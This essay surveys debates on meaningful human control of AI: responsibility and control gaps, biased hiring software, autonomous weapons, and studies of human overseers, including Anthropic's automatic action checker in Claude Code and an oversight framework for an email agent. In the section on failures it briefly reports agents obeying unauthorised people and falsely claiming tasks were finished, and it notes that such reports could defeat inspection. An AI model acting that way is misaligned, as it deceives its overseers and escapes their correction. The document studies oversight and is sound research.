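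The third option seems the best, but it turns the tracking condition into a demand that the system act well, so the condition no longer helps to show who is in control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, similarly describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI act according to human values.

Kozlovski also doubts that systems should always follow normative reasons. A gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino so that he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not clear that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's right to choose his own destination is itself a normative reason. Even if so, somebody would have to weigh that right against the child's education, and it would be odd to leave this to a car. Kozlovski suggests using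 the explicit moral domain that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, in which designers could state beforehand that the car does not evaluate its passengers' reasons for going somewhere.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even a designer who knew all the relevant normative reasons might not know what the system should do. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. After she has weighed everything, neither may be better, but they need not be equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, and often it doesn't. Raz thought people are in this position most of the time. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that theorists of meaningful human control have overlooked it.

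One of Kozlovski's examples is an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and poor conditions. He could negotiate with them or punish them, and he has to balance deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could assign a number to each consideration and calculate the best response, but the numbers would be invented. More data or computing power would not help, because there may be no best response to find.

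Kozlovski thinks the scale of proximal and distal reasons involves the same mistake, since it seems to require measuring reasons against one another. This is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who only need to rank reasons from proximal to distal. We can tell that a traffic law is more distal than an intention to turn left without measuring how much more. But the ranking doesn't help when the conflicting reasons are about equally distal, as deterrence and reconciliation are for the officer.

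Underdetermination also makes it harder for a person to answer for what a system does. Suppose that a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and its stated reason is the first patient's age. That is a valid reason, but there are also good reasons to choose the other patient, and the doctor can't explain why age outweighed them unless she knows what trade-offs the designers built into the program. Kozlovski adds that because any of the options would be reasonable in such cases, people may stop contesting recommendations and gradually lose ownership of their decisions.

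Kozlovski offers three directions for research, not a finished solution:

- **Flag the case.** Programs could detect underdetermined choices and pass them to a person.
- **Build in a way of choosing.** Designers could make a vague standard more precise, by selecting one of its legitimate meanings. Or they could draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that a person can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for choosing it.
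- **Rely less on reasons.** Engineers could look for ways of achieving meaningful human control that do not centre on reasons. Kozlovski thinks this might work for tracing in some systems, but probably not for tracking.

Flagging looks the most practical, but if Raz is right about how common these choices are, a program might return much of its work to people. It would also have to distinguish an underdetermined choice from a close one, which is difficult if it gives every option a score. Commitment seems better suited to people than to programs. Someone who commits herself to the clarinet is partly deciding what sort of person to be, and it is hard to see how software could do this for her.

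### Who should answer

The tracing condition can determine who is responsible on its own only if it picks out the right people. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft, Kuilman (2025) argues that causes and knowledge are not enough to identify them. The main example is Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom the French authorities began to prosecute in 2024 for facilitating crimes by its users. Durov objected that nobody would want to innovate if designers had to answer for such things.

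Durov helped cause the crimes in the sense that he built the app the criminals used. But a causal test would also hold responsible an engineer who built one small part without understanding the whole, and years can pass between a design decision and the harm. A better test would require that the person knew, or should have known, what would happen. No designer can foresee every use of a product, so one must still decide how much foresight to expect, which cannot be determined from what the designer knew.

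Technology can also affect what its users are able to know. Kuilman adapts a thought experiment about a brain implant that helps weak-willed people act on their own judgement. In Kuilman's version, the implant changes how much evidence a person considers sufficient. She still acts on the reasons she sees, but the action hardly seems her own. A biased search engine may have a similar but milder effect. Its user chooses sensibly among the documents on her screen, without knowing what is missing. Unlike the person with the implant, she could look for contrary evidence, but she may never think to.

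Designers cannot know every fact, value and group of people that will turn out to matter. Kuilman calls this the problem of relevancy, and wants people to be able to contest a system throughout its life so that its makers can learn what they left out. The problem also affects tracking, because engineers can't make a system follow reasons they have never heard of.

Asking who has taken responsibility, as Fischer and Ravizza do, is also not enough because, as Kuilman points out, a designer who never learned to feel responsible for her products would escape responsibility for them.

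Kuilman therefore adds norms based on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Under these norms, responsibility depends on who influences the relevant social processes, who benefits from them and who can change them. Durov stood to gain from Telegram's success and could have changed the large, anonymous groups that made it attractive to criminals. On this view, he is responsible even if he did not foresee any particular crime.

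This has the advantage of making it harder for a company to escape responsibility by pleading ignorance. But Kuilman makes an exception for intentional misuse, unless the company stands by and lets it happen. Criminals presumably misused Telegram on purpose, so Durov's responsibility depends on whether he stood by, and it is hard to accuse him of that without asking what he knew. Profiting from a product may also be a good reason to make someone pay for the damage it does, but it is a weaker reason to blame him for that damage.

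### Missing control instead of missing responsibility

Kuilman and the defenders of the tracing condition want to make sure that someone answers for the harm a system does. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the lack of such a person is the real problem. They argue that no one is to blame for some harms, and that when blame is appropriate, it is indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They conclude that there are no responsibility gaps.

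Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further in a later paper, *Artificial agents*. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine or organisation did, but nobody can be blamed. They argue that the idea of such a gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

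The argument may work against their definition, but Matthias's worry does not depend on that definition. A person can think it is bad to replace an accountable person with a machine without thinking that blame is fitting when the machine fails.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see gaps too readily. Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon with a human war criminal. They argue that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and that we don't see a gap in blame when a young child does damage. They also respond to the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, arguing that anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

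In their view, the real danger is a control gap, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have. A drunk driver can turn the wheel but can't respond properly to the reasons for turning it. A machine may be unable to respond to moral reasons at all, but its makers can build it to act as if it did. Whether it does so well enough depends on the risk it poses to other people. If a careful, sober driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes, the risk she posed was acceptable, but the drunk driver's was not. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human driver, since we forgive some weaknesses in humans that we need not accept in a product.

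Those who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close control gaps. Meaningful human control is one way to do this. The others are safety engineering, social control and giving the machine genuine moral agency, if that is possible. This approach has the advantage that nobody has to wait for an accident. The Tesla arguably had a control gap on every trip in which its driver stopped paying attention, including the trips that ended safely.

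Not everyone accepts that control gaps can replace responsibility gaps. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) criticise attempts to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem or reduce it to one of its dimensions. Blame is only one kind of responsibility. After a welfare office wrongly stops someone's payments, for example, everyone may agree that a careless supplier is to blame, while no official can explain the decision to the person affected. Veluwenkamp himself has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that philosophers replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

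### What the control is for

Some of these disagreements arise because people want different things from human control. Robbins titled a 2023 article *The many meanings of meaningful human control*. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) identifies five purposes of human control and argues that one should state the purpose before deciding where to put the human. The last column of the table applies these purposes to hiring.

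| Purpose | What it calls for | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | A human wherever tests show that one reduces errors | Reviewers at the stage where they catch the most mistakes |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of responsibility, and some way to learn why a decision was made | A named manager who has good grounds for relying on the software |
| Morality and dignity | A human who makes the final decision | A person who decides on each rejection |
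| Democratic engagement and consent | Enough understanding for those affected to consent or object | Applicants who can see and challenge the reasons for their scores |
| Institutional stability | Reasons for the public to trust the institution, even if the control is only apparent | A visible reviewer, even one who changes nothing |

These purposes can conflict. Requiring a human to approve every shot a ship fires at a swarm of drones may preserve someone's responsibility, but could make the ship less safe by slowing its defences. The purposes also call for different explanations. A user who cares only about safety may only need to know when not to trust the system, while someone who is to be responsible for its decisions needs enough information to form a justified belief about them.

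The last purpose, reassurance, is awkward because a safety driver who reassures pedestrians without making the car safer is not much better than the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason for human control. If it is the actual reason, an institution should at least not mistake the result for safety or accountability.

### One hiring program, several verdicts

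Kozlovski discusses a case that shows how these views differ. Herbert has the final say over hiring at his company. On the advice of a program, he rejects an applicant named April, and the job goes to Abigail. The program is biased against Black women. Herbert doesn't know this, because the program gives no explanations, and its accreditation gives him good reason to trust it.

The program fails the tracking condition if the relevant reasons are normative, because April's race and sex do not count against hiring her. It also fails on the scale of proximal and distal reasons, provided that there is a law against discrimination at the distal end. The verdicts differ if the company's directors are prejudiced and no such law exists. The program would then follow the directors' motivating reasons very well, but it would still fail on Veluwenkamp's view, which does not depend on what the directors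 want or what the law allows.

It is harder to say who should answer to April. Kozlovski takes this version of the case from a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues, who hold that Herbert is not directly to blame because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating. Under the original tracing condition, we would look for someone else, perhaps at the supplier, who understood the program and accepted responsibility for it. If there was no such person, there is a responsibility gap.

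Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would ask whether the supplier or the accrediting body had been careless. If so, whoever was careless is indirectly to blame. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, but the program still has a control gap that those in charge of it must close. Kuilman would hold the supplier responsible even then, and perhaps Herbert's company too, as long as they benefited from the program and had the power to change it. This disagreement matters because a program can pick up a bias from past decisions without anyone intending it. Kuilman's view seems more useful for deciding who should compensate April, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's for deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

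Suppose the supplier removes the bias. Abigail has more experience, April has broader skills, and neither is the better candidate. The program ranks Abigail first. Veluwenkamp's account gives no grounds for complaint because normative reasons support the choice. Kozlovski would want the program to flag the case for Herbert, or its designers to disclose how they had weighed experience against skills. Herbert's own choice would affect only one vacancy, but a program used by hundreds of employers may settle such cases the same way every time, so that people like April keep losing to people like Abigail even though no single rejection is unreasonable.

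Handing these cases back to Herbert would mean that he could explain the decisions as his own. It would also let April appeal to him, if he has the time and authority to change the result. It would not make the choices more accurate, because there is no better candidate for him to find.

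## Must a human be able to step in while the system is running?

Herbert can overrule the hiring program because it pauses for his decision, but many systems don't pause. A missile defence system may have fired before its operator understands the alarm, and an AI agent, which pursues a goal through many steps with little human input, may send thirty emails while its owner is in a meeting. One response is to insist that a person be able to intervene at any moment. Another is to settle everything important before the system starts.

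### Wood's thermostat

Wood thinks that limits set beforehand can be enough, even for a weapon that nobody can call back. His example is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it switches the heating and cooling on and off without further input from him. Because the thermostat does what he intended, he controls the temperature. If a colleague with a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat has no way to detect it.

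Because a thermostat might seem too simple to count as autonomous, Wood imagines a cleverer one that senses how warm he feels and gets better at this through machine learning. He can change its settings only in the early morning. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. If he forgets about his colleague, the colleague may fall ill. In Wood's view, the thermostat is still under meaningful human control all day, but he has used that control badly, like someone who fires a gun blindly into the air.

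Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition because such weapons could not follow legal reasoning or adjust to morally important changes around them. Wood objects to the condition, arguing that international law does not require weapons to follow reasons and that many of the tools we control can't follow any.

Wood is surely right that he would be to blame for the cold room. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to reasons, and Wood and his thermostat together did not respond to the colleague's illness. And if Wood remembers the colleague at noon, he knows why the room should be warmer but can't warm it. He could still move the meeting, but a commander who learns something new after launching a weapon may have no such alternative.

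### Narrowing what the machine can do

Wood thinks people need to be in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", in which they set the rules that a weapon follows. Welsh distinguishes this from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out those rules. Wood's practical advice does not depend on the thermostat example.

An anti-tank weapon might find its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations, and be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers probably aren't. She can choose a version with a short range and set it to switch off after an hour. She can require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings that it must never attack. She might turn off the vibration sensor on soft ground,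 where tanks may cause little vibration. Each of these choices limits what the weapon can do.

Mistakes remain possible, and Wood compares them to those of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier controls the grenade even though civilians may be inside. This comparison works best when little time passes between the decision and the explosion. In an hour, a road crew could arrive with a bulldozer. If the commander sees them and can't recall the weapon, limits that were sensible at launch are no longer good enough. Wood says precautions must be more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow. That seems right, but at some point the best precaution may be a way to call off the weapon. Wood shows that people can sometimes have control without being able to intervene, but he doesn't settle how often they would be better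 off with both.

He also makes the large assumptions that the people using these weapons are trying to obey the law and that the weapons do not keep learning after they are deployed. The second assumption is a little inconsistent with the example of a thermostat that seems to improve itself in use.

### Bans in disguise

Wood complains that some accounts of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". If control requires a person to direct or supervise each attack as it happens, and no weapon is permissible without such control, then nobody may use an off-the-loop weapon, whatever limits its users set. The same rule would forbid some missile defences that armies have used for decades. It might even forbid ordinary munitions that scatter over an area, if each strike counts as a separate attack.

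Wood directs the complaint at Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, among others. He acknowledges in a footnote that both have openly campaigned for a ban, so the word "disguise" is a little unfair to them. The complaint is more useful as a warning to anyone who adopts their definition without noticing how much it excludes, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Someone who believes every attack needs fresh human judgement will accept that off-the-loop weapons are impermissible, and may want an exception for missile defence.

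### Extending a will or replacing it

Wood thinks automation can preserve control when it extends a person's will, but not when the person offloads their will onto it. If an officer decides to destroy the tanks in a certain area and sends a weapon that can do this, the weapon extends her will, provided she understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. A decision-support program that recommends targets may have the opposite effect, because the officer comes in only after the recommendation has shaped how she sees the situation. If she simply defers to it, Wood says, she is no longer controlling anything, even though she approves every strike.

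On this view, an operator in the loop may have less control than a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can stop, which reverses the usual ranking. Wood adds that decision-support programs need not replace anyone's judgement, and that design and training make a large difference. The weapons he prefers could raise a similar problem. A busy commander might fill in the operating area, the sensor settings and the list of forbidden targets by accepting whatever the planning software suggests, and her will would then be missing from the policy loop too.

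### What the work may do to the operator

Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, also worries about people deferring to machines, but she is much less hopeful about the alternatives. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects the idea that an intelligent weapon is a passive tool. Operators work within a network of sensors, software and screens, which affects what they notice and which actions they consider possible.

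Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Schwarz starts from Fischer and Ravizza's account of taking responsibility. She describes three obstacles an operator faces in meeting its conditions.

The first is how people think when they work with computers. We use quick, automatic reasoning for routine matters and slower, deliberate reasoning for difficult ones. Fast machines encourage quick reasoning, in which we tend to overlook doubts and missing evidence. The result is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for information that contradicts it. Experience might help, but frequent software updates can prevent an operator from forming a reliable picture of how her system behaves.

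The operator may also lack the knowledge to object. If a human commander gives an order that seems to put dark-skinned people at greater risk, she probably knows something about his training and prejudices, which helps her judge whether to challenge him. She may know nothing comparable about a program whose training data has made it worse at recognising dark-skinned people.

Finally, a person has little time to step in. Automatic ship defences such as Phalanx finish their work within seconds. The US Army designed a targeting program called ATLAS to acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as soldiers could by hand. The army stresses that the program only lists "objects of interest" and that a person chooses from them, but the list is meant to speed up that choice.

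Schwarz fears that people who work like this will get too little practice at making moral decisions about killing and will gradually lose the ability. She still values meaningful human control as a legal minimum, but doubts that anyone can exercise it over intelligent weapons in a morally adequate way. Wood could answer that Schwarz has described the firing loop, and that a commander planning an attack the day before has time to think. Schwarz would probably reply that the commander plans with similar software and data.

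Schwarz's claim about the loss of moral skill is a prediction about how people change over years. She supports it with theory and general research on automation, but does not compare the same operators before and after. Two recent experiments with military cadets come somewhat closer to that comparison.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, weighing soldiers' lives against civilians'. Saving all the civilians would result in about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million. Each cadet chose once alone, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after it recommended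 minimising civilian deaths.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer. The robot had almost the same effect as the human. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer after its first recommendation, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human.

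Cadets who change their minds about millions of deaths twice in one sitting do not seem sure of their own judgement. But nobody answered the questions again without advice, so some of them might have changed their answers anyway, perhaps because they thought they were expected to. It is also harder to blame the machine when a human adviser produced similar results, since armies have long given their officers human advisers.

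In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. They reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI, as Schwarz would expect. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their own actions, rose in the morally difficult cases. The cadets may therefore have felt more ownership of the decisions than they reported. Neither experiment shows people losing a skill, which would take much longer to observe.

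### Do overseers control anything?

People who oversee a machine may not stop its mistakes. Ben Green raised this doubt in a 2022 review, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments in which people classified blurry images as enemies or civilians in a simulated drone war. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Although the agent's replies were random, which the participants did not know, their confidence depended on whether it agreed with them.

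Researchers need a careful way to measure such deference, since people also make many mistakes on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, discusses a strict test that counts the cases in which a person was right at first and then gave in to a wrong suggestion. This test isolates the harm done by the advice, but it doesn't measure how often a person would catch a machine's error if the machine answered first. Most oversight rules rely on people catching errors in that situation.

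The European Commission supported an experiment that resembles Herbert's situation. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes how human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a program designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. The 1,411 participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair program did reduce gender bias, but not bias based on nationality.

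People may fail to correct an AI partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. An employer could reduce the effort, for instance by making it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

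The largest reported difference between human and automatic checking comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers so that a separate program examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In October, it announced that it would extend this arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

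Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with an automatic check in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that it had allowed. By subtraction, 110 of the dangerous commands were stopped by neither.

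The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about five per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved more than four out of five. Some may have cared less because the computers were not their own. Others may not have understood the command, in which case fewer interruptions would not have helped.

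Evidence from real use is weaker but consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic checking. However, users were not randomly assigned, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

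*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to observe what overseers do in real settings. Still, the results so far make it hard to believe that a person has control just because the system requires her approval. They do not show that the automatic check solves every problem people wanted a human to solve. Anthropic measured safety, but somebody also has to answer for the damage if the check lets a dangerous command through, and it is less obvious who when no user approved the command.

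Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to engage more with plans, which suggests that they might be more useful reviewing those than individual actions. A user may reject a plan merely because she would prefer a different one, rather than because she has noticed a danger. But the difference does suggest that people have opinions about what an agent should be trying to do, even when they have none about the commands it uses.

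### An agent that answers the mail

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build a theory of control around decisions of this larger kind. Their example is the head of a research group who puts an AI agent in charge of her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

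She could approve every message before it goes out. Doing this properly would mean reading each email, recalling the background and considering the reply, which is most of the work she wanted to hand over. If she were careless, she could approve a harmful message, much as the testers approved dangerous commands. She could instead let the agent run and read a monthly summary, but the harm might be done by then, and the summary might not reveal it.

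Some harms only become visible across many actions. Suppose that in one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a minor topic. Most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research head regards teaching them as one of her main duties and would be appalled by the pattern, but she might have approved each refusal individually. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has a good reason to see it, but together they are more readers than the author of a confidential draft should have to accept.

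Baum and colleagues use the term "reactive" oversight for checking and intervening while an agent acts or afterwards. They want to add "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person responsible sets out beforehand what the agent should take into account. This is meant to make the agent follow that person's distal reasons, such as her duty to her students, as well as proximal ones, such as her reason for declining a particular meeting.

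She does this in what they call a normative agenda, a written statement of the terms on which she delegates the work. It has four kinds of content, which she might fill in like this:

- **Purposes.** Keep the correspondence moving and protect time for research, but give students' requests for supervision priority over interviews.
- **Limits of authority.** Arrange and decline meetings. Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
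- **Considerations.** Students depend on regular supervision, collaborators expect confidentiality, and the group's reputation matters.
- **Triggers for asking her.** Ask before declining the same student twice in a month, before answering a complaint, and whenever the instructions conflict.

She doesn't have to invent all of this, because much of it comes with her job. Her university has rules on confidentiality, and supervising students is part of her role. But her different roles will conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She also can't write down every exception. She may tell the agent to decline requests from journalists she doesn't know, and then an old collaborator contacts her on behalf of a newspaper. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to give reasons as well as rules, so that the agent can use the reasons to decide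 what to do when a rule doesn't fit.

How she gives her instructions may affect her own behaviour as well as the agent's. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let people use a machine to report the results of die rolls, which gave them a chance to cheat for profit. Some specified which number the machine should report for each result, while others only chose a point on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, cheating was less common when people gave explicit rules, and over 80 per cent cheated when they only set a goal. An instruction to "save me as much time as possible" might similarly let the research head neglect her students without having to decide to. This is a reason to prefer a detailed agenda, and it also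 applies to the commanders Wood relies on.

### Running, inspecting and revising

Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agent follow its agenda, which they expect people to combine. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. They can build in restrictions that deny it access to certain tools. And they can add outside safeguards that stop the agent or call a person when it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. Claude Code has simple versions of these outside safeguards. Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, and the check goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

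Reactive oversight therefore still happens, but the agenda determines when. The agent interrupts the research head when a student is about to be turned away for the second time, so she doesn't have to watch it all day. This works only if she can judge the case when it reaches her. She has more control if the agent interrupts her once a week with something she understands than if it asks her 50 times a day about things she doesn't.

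After the agent has run for a while, she compares what it did with the agenda. In the first week she finds the students it refused and realises she had never written down how much supervision mattered to her, so she adds the rule about asking. She sees the forwarded manuscripts and realises she wants stricter confidentiality than her university requires. She also finds choices the agenda left open, and she may hear from a student or collaborator who objects to what the agent did. She revises the agenda, runs the agent under the new version, and inspects what it did again. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should leave her with a better account of what she wants.

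For this to be possible, the software must let her state reasons with exceptions, keep records that a busy person can read, and apply her changes soon enough to affect the next week's mail. She might also test a draft agenda on simulated messages before letting the agent handle real ones.

Learning from the first week works well when its mistakes can be corrected. She can apologise to the students and find them new appointments, but she can't recall a confidential manuscript from six inboxes, and a commander can't reverse a first week of mistaken attacks. For actions that nobody can undo, the agenda needs a firm prohibition or a request for approval from the start, which brings back some of the interruptions the agent was supposed to avoid.

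### When it goes wrong

Baum and colleagues list four failures, which the table applies to the secretary.

| Failure | In the secretary's case | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never mentions supervision, so the agent treats students' requests as ordinary mail | The research head |
| Translation: the software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | She writes that students come first except when a funder's report is due, and the software drops the exception | The provider |
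| Compliance: the agent does not keep to the agenda | It sends out a manuscript despite the prohibition | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody properly compares what happened with the agenda | She never opens the records, or they are too long for anyone to read | The research head if she neglected them, the provider if they were unreadable |

Tests of working agents have already found compliance failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and others cited by Baum and colleagues, some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. Some also reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An agent that makes false reports could also defeat inspection if its owner relies on the agent's own account of the week.

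Harm can also occur when nobody has failed. Perhaps the agenda was sensible, the software worked, she read the records, and a confidential draft still leaked in a way no one could have foreseen. Matthias would see a responsibility gap here. Baum and colleagues say that she remains answerable, which means she owes the people affected an explanation if they demand one. She is not necessarily to blame. She might show that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit that it did and explain why she could not have known.

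The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody can respond to a danger she couldn't foresee. The reply, from earlier work by Kiener, is that it is enough that she had an opportunity beforehand to take precautions against leaks in general. This seems enough to entitle the collaborator to an explanation. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that whether she also owes him compensation is a separate question.

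### The illusion of control

All this produces a lot of paperwork, and a person can keep perfect records about a system she does not control. The agenda might be a standard form, and the inspection might amount to a signature. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously. They cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) as evidence that a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions she has not really controlled. That study is based on workshops in which people checked an automatic grading system and designed better screens for doing so.

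They reply that their requirements make an illusion easier to recognise, though they don't claim to prevent it. An outsider could tell whether the research head has written an agenda that gives reasons or just a checklist. If she has compared a month of refusals with her duty to students, the revisions should show some trace of it. And she gains little by pretending, because she is answerable whether or not she did the work.

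This reply is fair, but it depends on someone doing the inspections. If the research head skips them, the refused students are most likely to notice a problem, but each of them sees only one polite refusal. Baum and colleagues say that affected people need recognised standing and resources to contest what an agent does, and that their own theory can't supply these. Inspection is also the kind of tedious work that people do badly when they have to keep at it. Unlike approving commands one at a time, she can do it when she has time, and it lets her see patterns. But nobody yet knows how well people inspect or how quickly they tire of it, and Baum and colleagues list both as questions for future experiments.

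They think current agents probably do not meet their theory's requirements in any demanding sense. Where effective oversight of a high-risk use depends on those requirements, they think people should postpone the use until agents meet them. The research head, for example, may have to keep answering her own mail for a while. An overseer therefore also has to decide whether to use the agent at all.

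## Should autonomous weapons be kept under control or given up?

The head of a research group who doubts her AI agent can stop using it for email, but a state that gives up autonomous weapons may face an enemy that uses them. States have discussed whether to control or give up these weapons for more than ten years in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of its five protocols sets rules for one kind of weapon, and most of the argument is about whether to add a sixth for autonomous weapons.

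### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of the laws of war, wants states to give up some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In 2021 it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee and those that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons, but only against certain targets, within a limited time and area, and under the supervision of a person who can stop the attack.

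The first prohibition follows from existing law, which forbids attacks that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't tell whether her attack is lawful. The tracing condition would also fail, since it requires somebody who understands the weapon's possible effects. A weapon that is predictable on the open sea may be unpredictable in a town, so the draft rules that experts discussed in August 2026 prohibited use wherever a weapon's effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited.

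The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, like those in Sparrow's bombed column, and a weapon would have to recognise them. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. The ban would cover even a weapon that recognised every surrender, so it would require states to give up a technology and not just control it better.

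For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A tank is still a military objective when it is empty. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but the law protects it again once it returns to civilian use, and a weapon sent to destroy it might strike after that without detecting the change.

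But tanks have crews, who can also surrender. A weapon that recognises only tanks doesn't target people in the ICRC's sense, although it will kill the people inside. The limit on targets protects civilians better than it protects soldiers who have stopped fighting.

### Five levels of control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) divide weapons more finely. They think a human must do three things: catch mistakes that a person would avoid, be someone a court can hold responsible for a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. As an example of such a mistake, an image-recognition system in one set of tests mistook school buses for ostriches.

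No single rule for all weapons seems to secure these three things. The Dutch government had suggested that the control commanders exercise when planning an attack is enough, but that would let a weapon search for hours with nobody checking whether civilians had arrived. A rule against all autonomy would forbid missile defences that few people object to. Wood calls this kind of result a ban in disguise. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

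| Level | What the human and the machine do | When it would be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Always, as far as control is concerned |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Always, as far as control is concerned |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | By agreed exception, for example against targets that humans chose at the planning stage |
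| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects |
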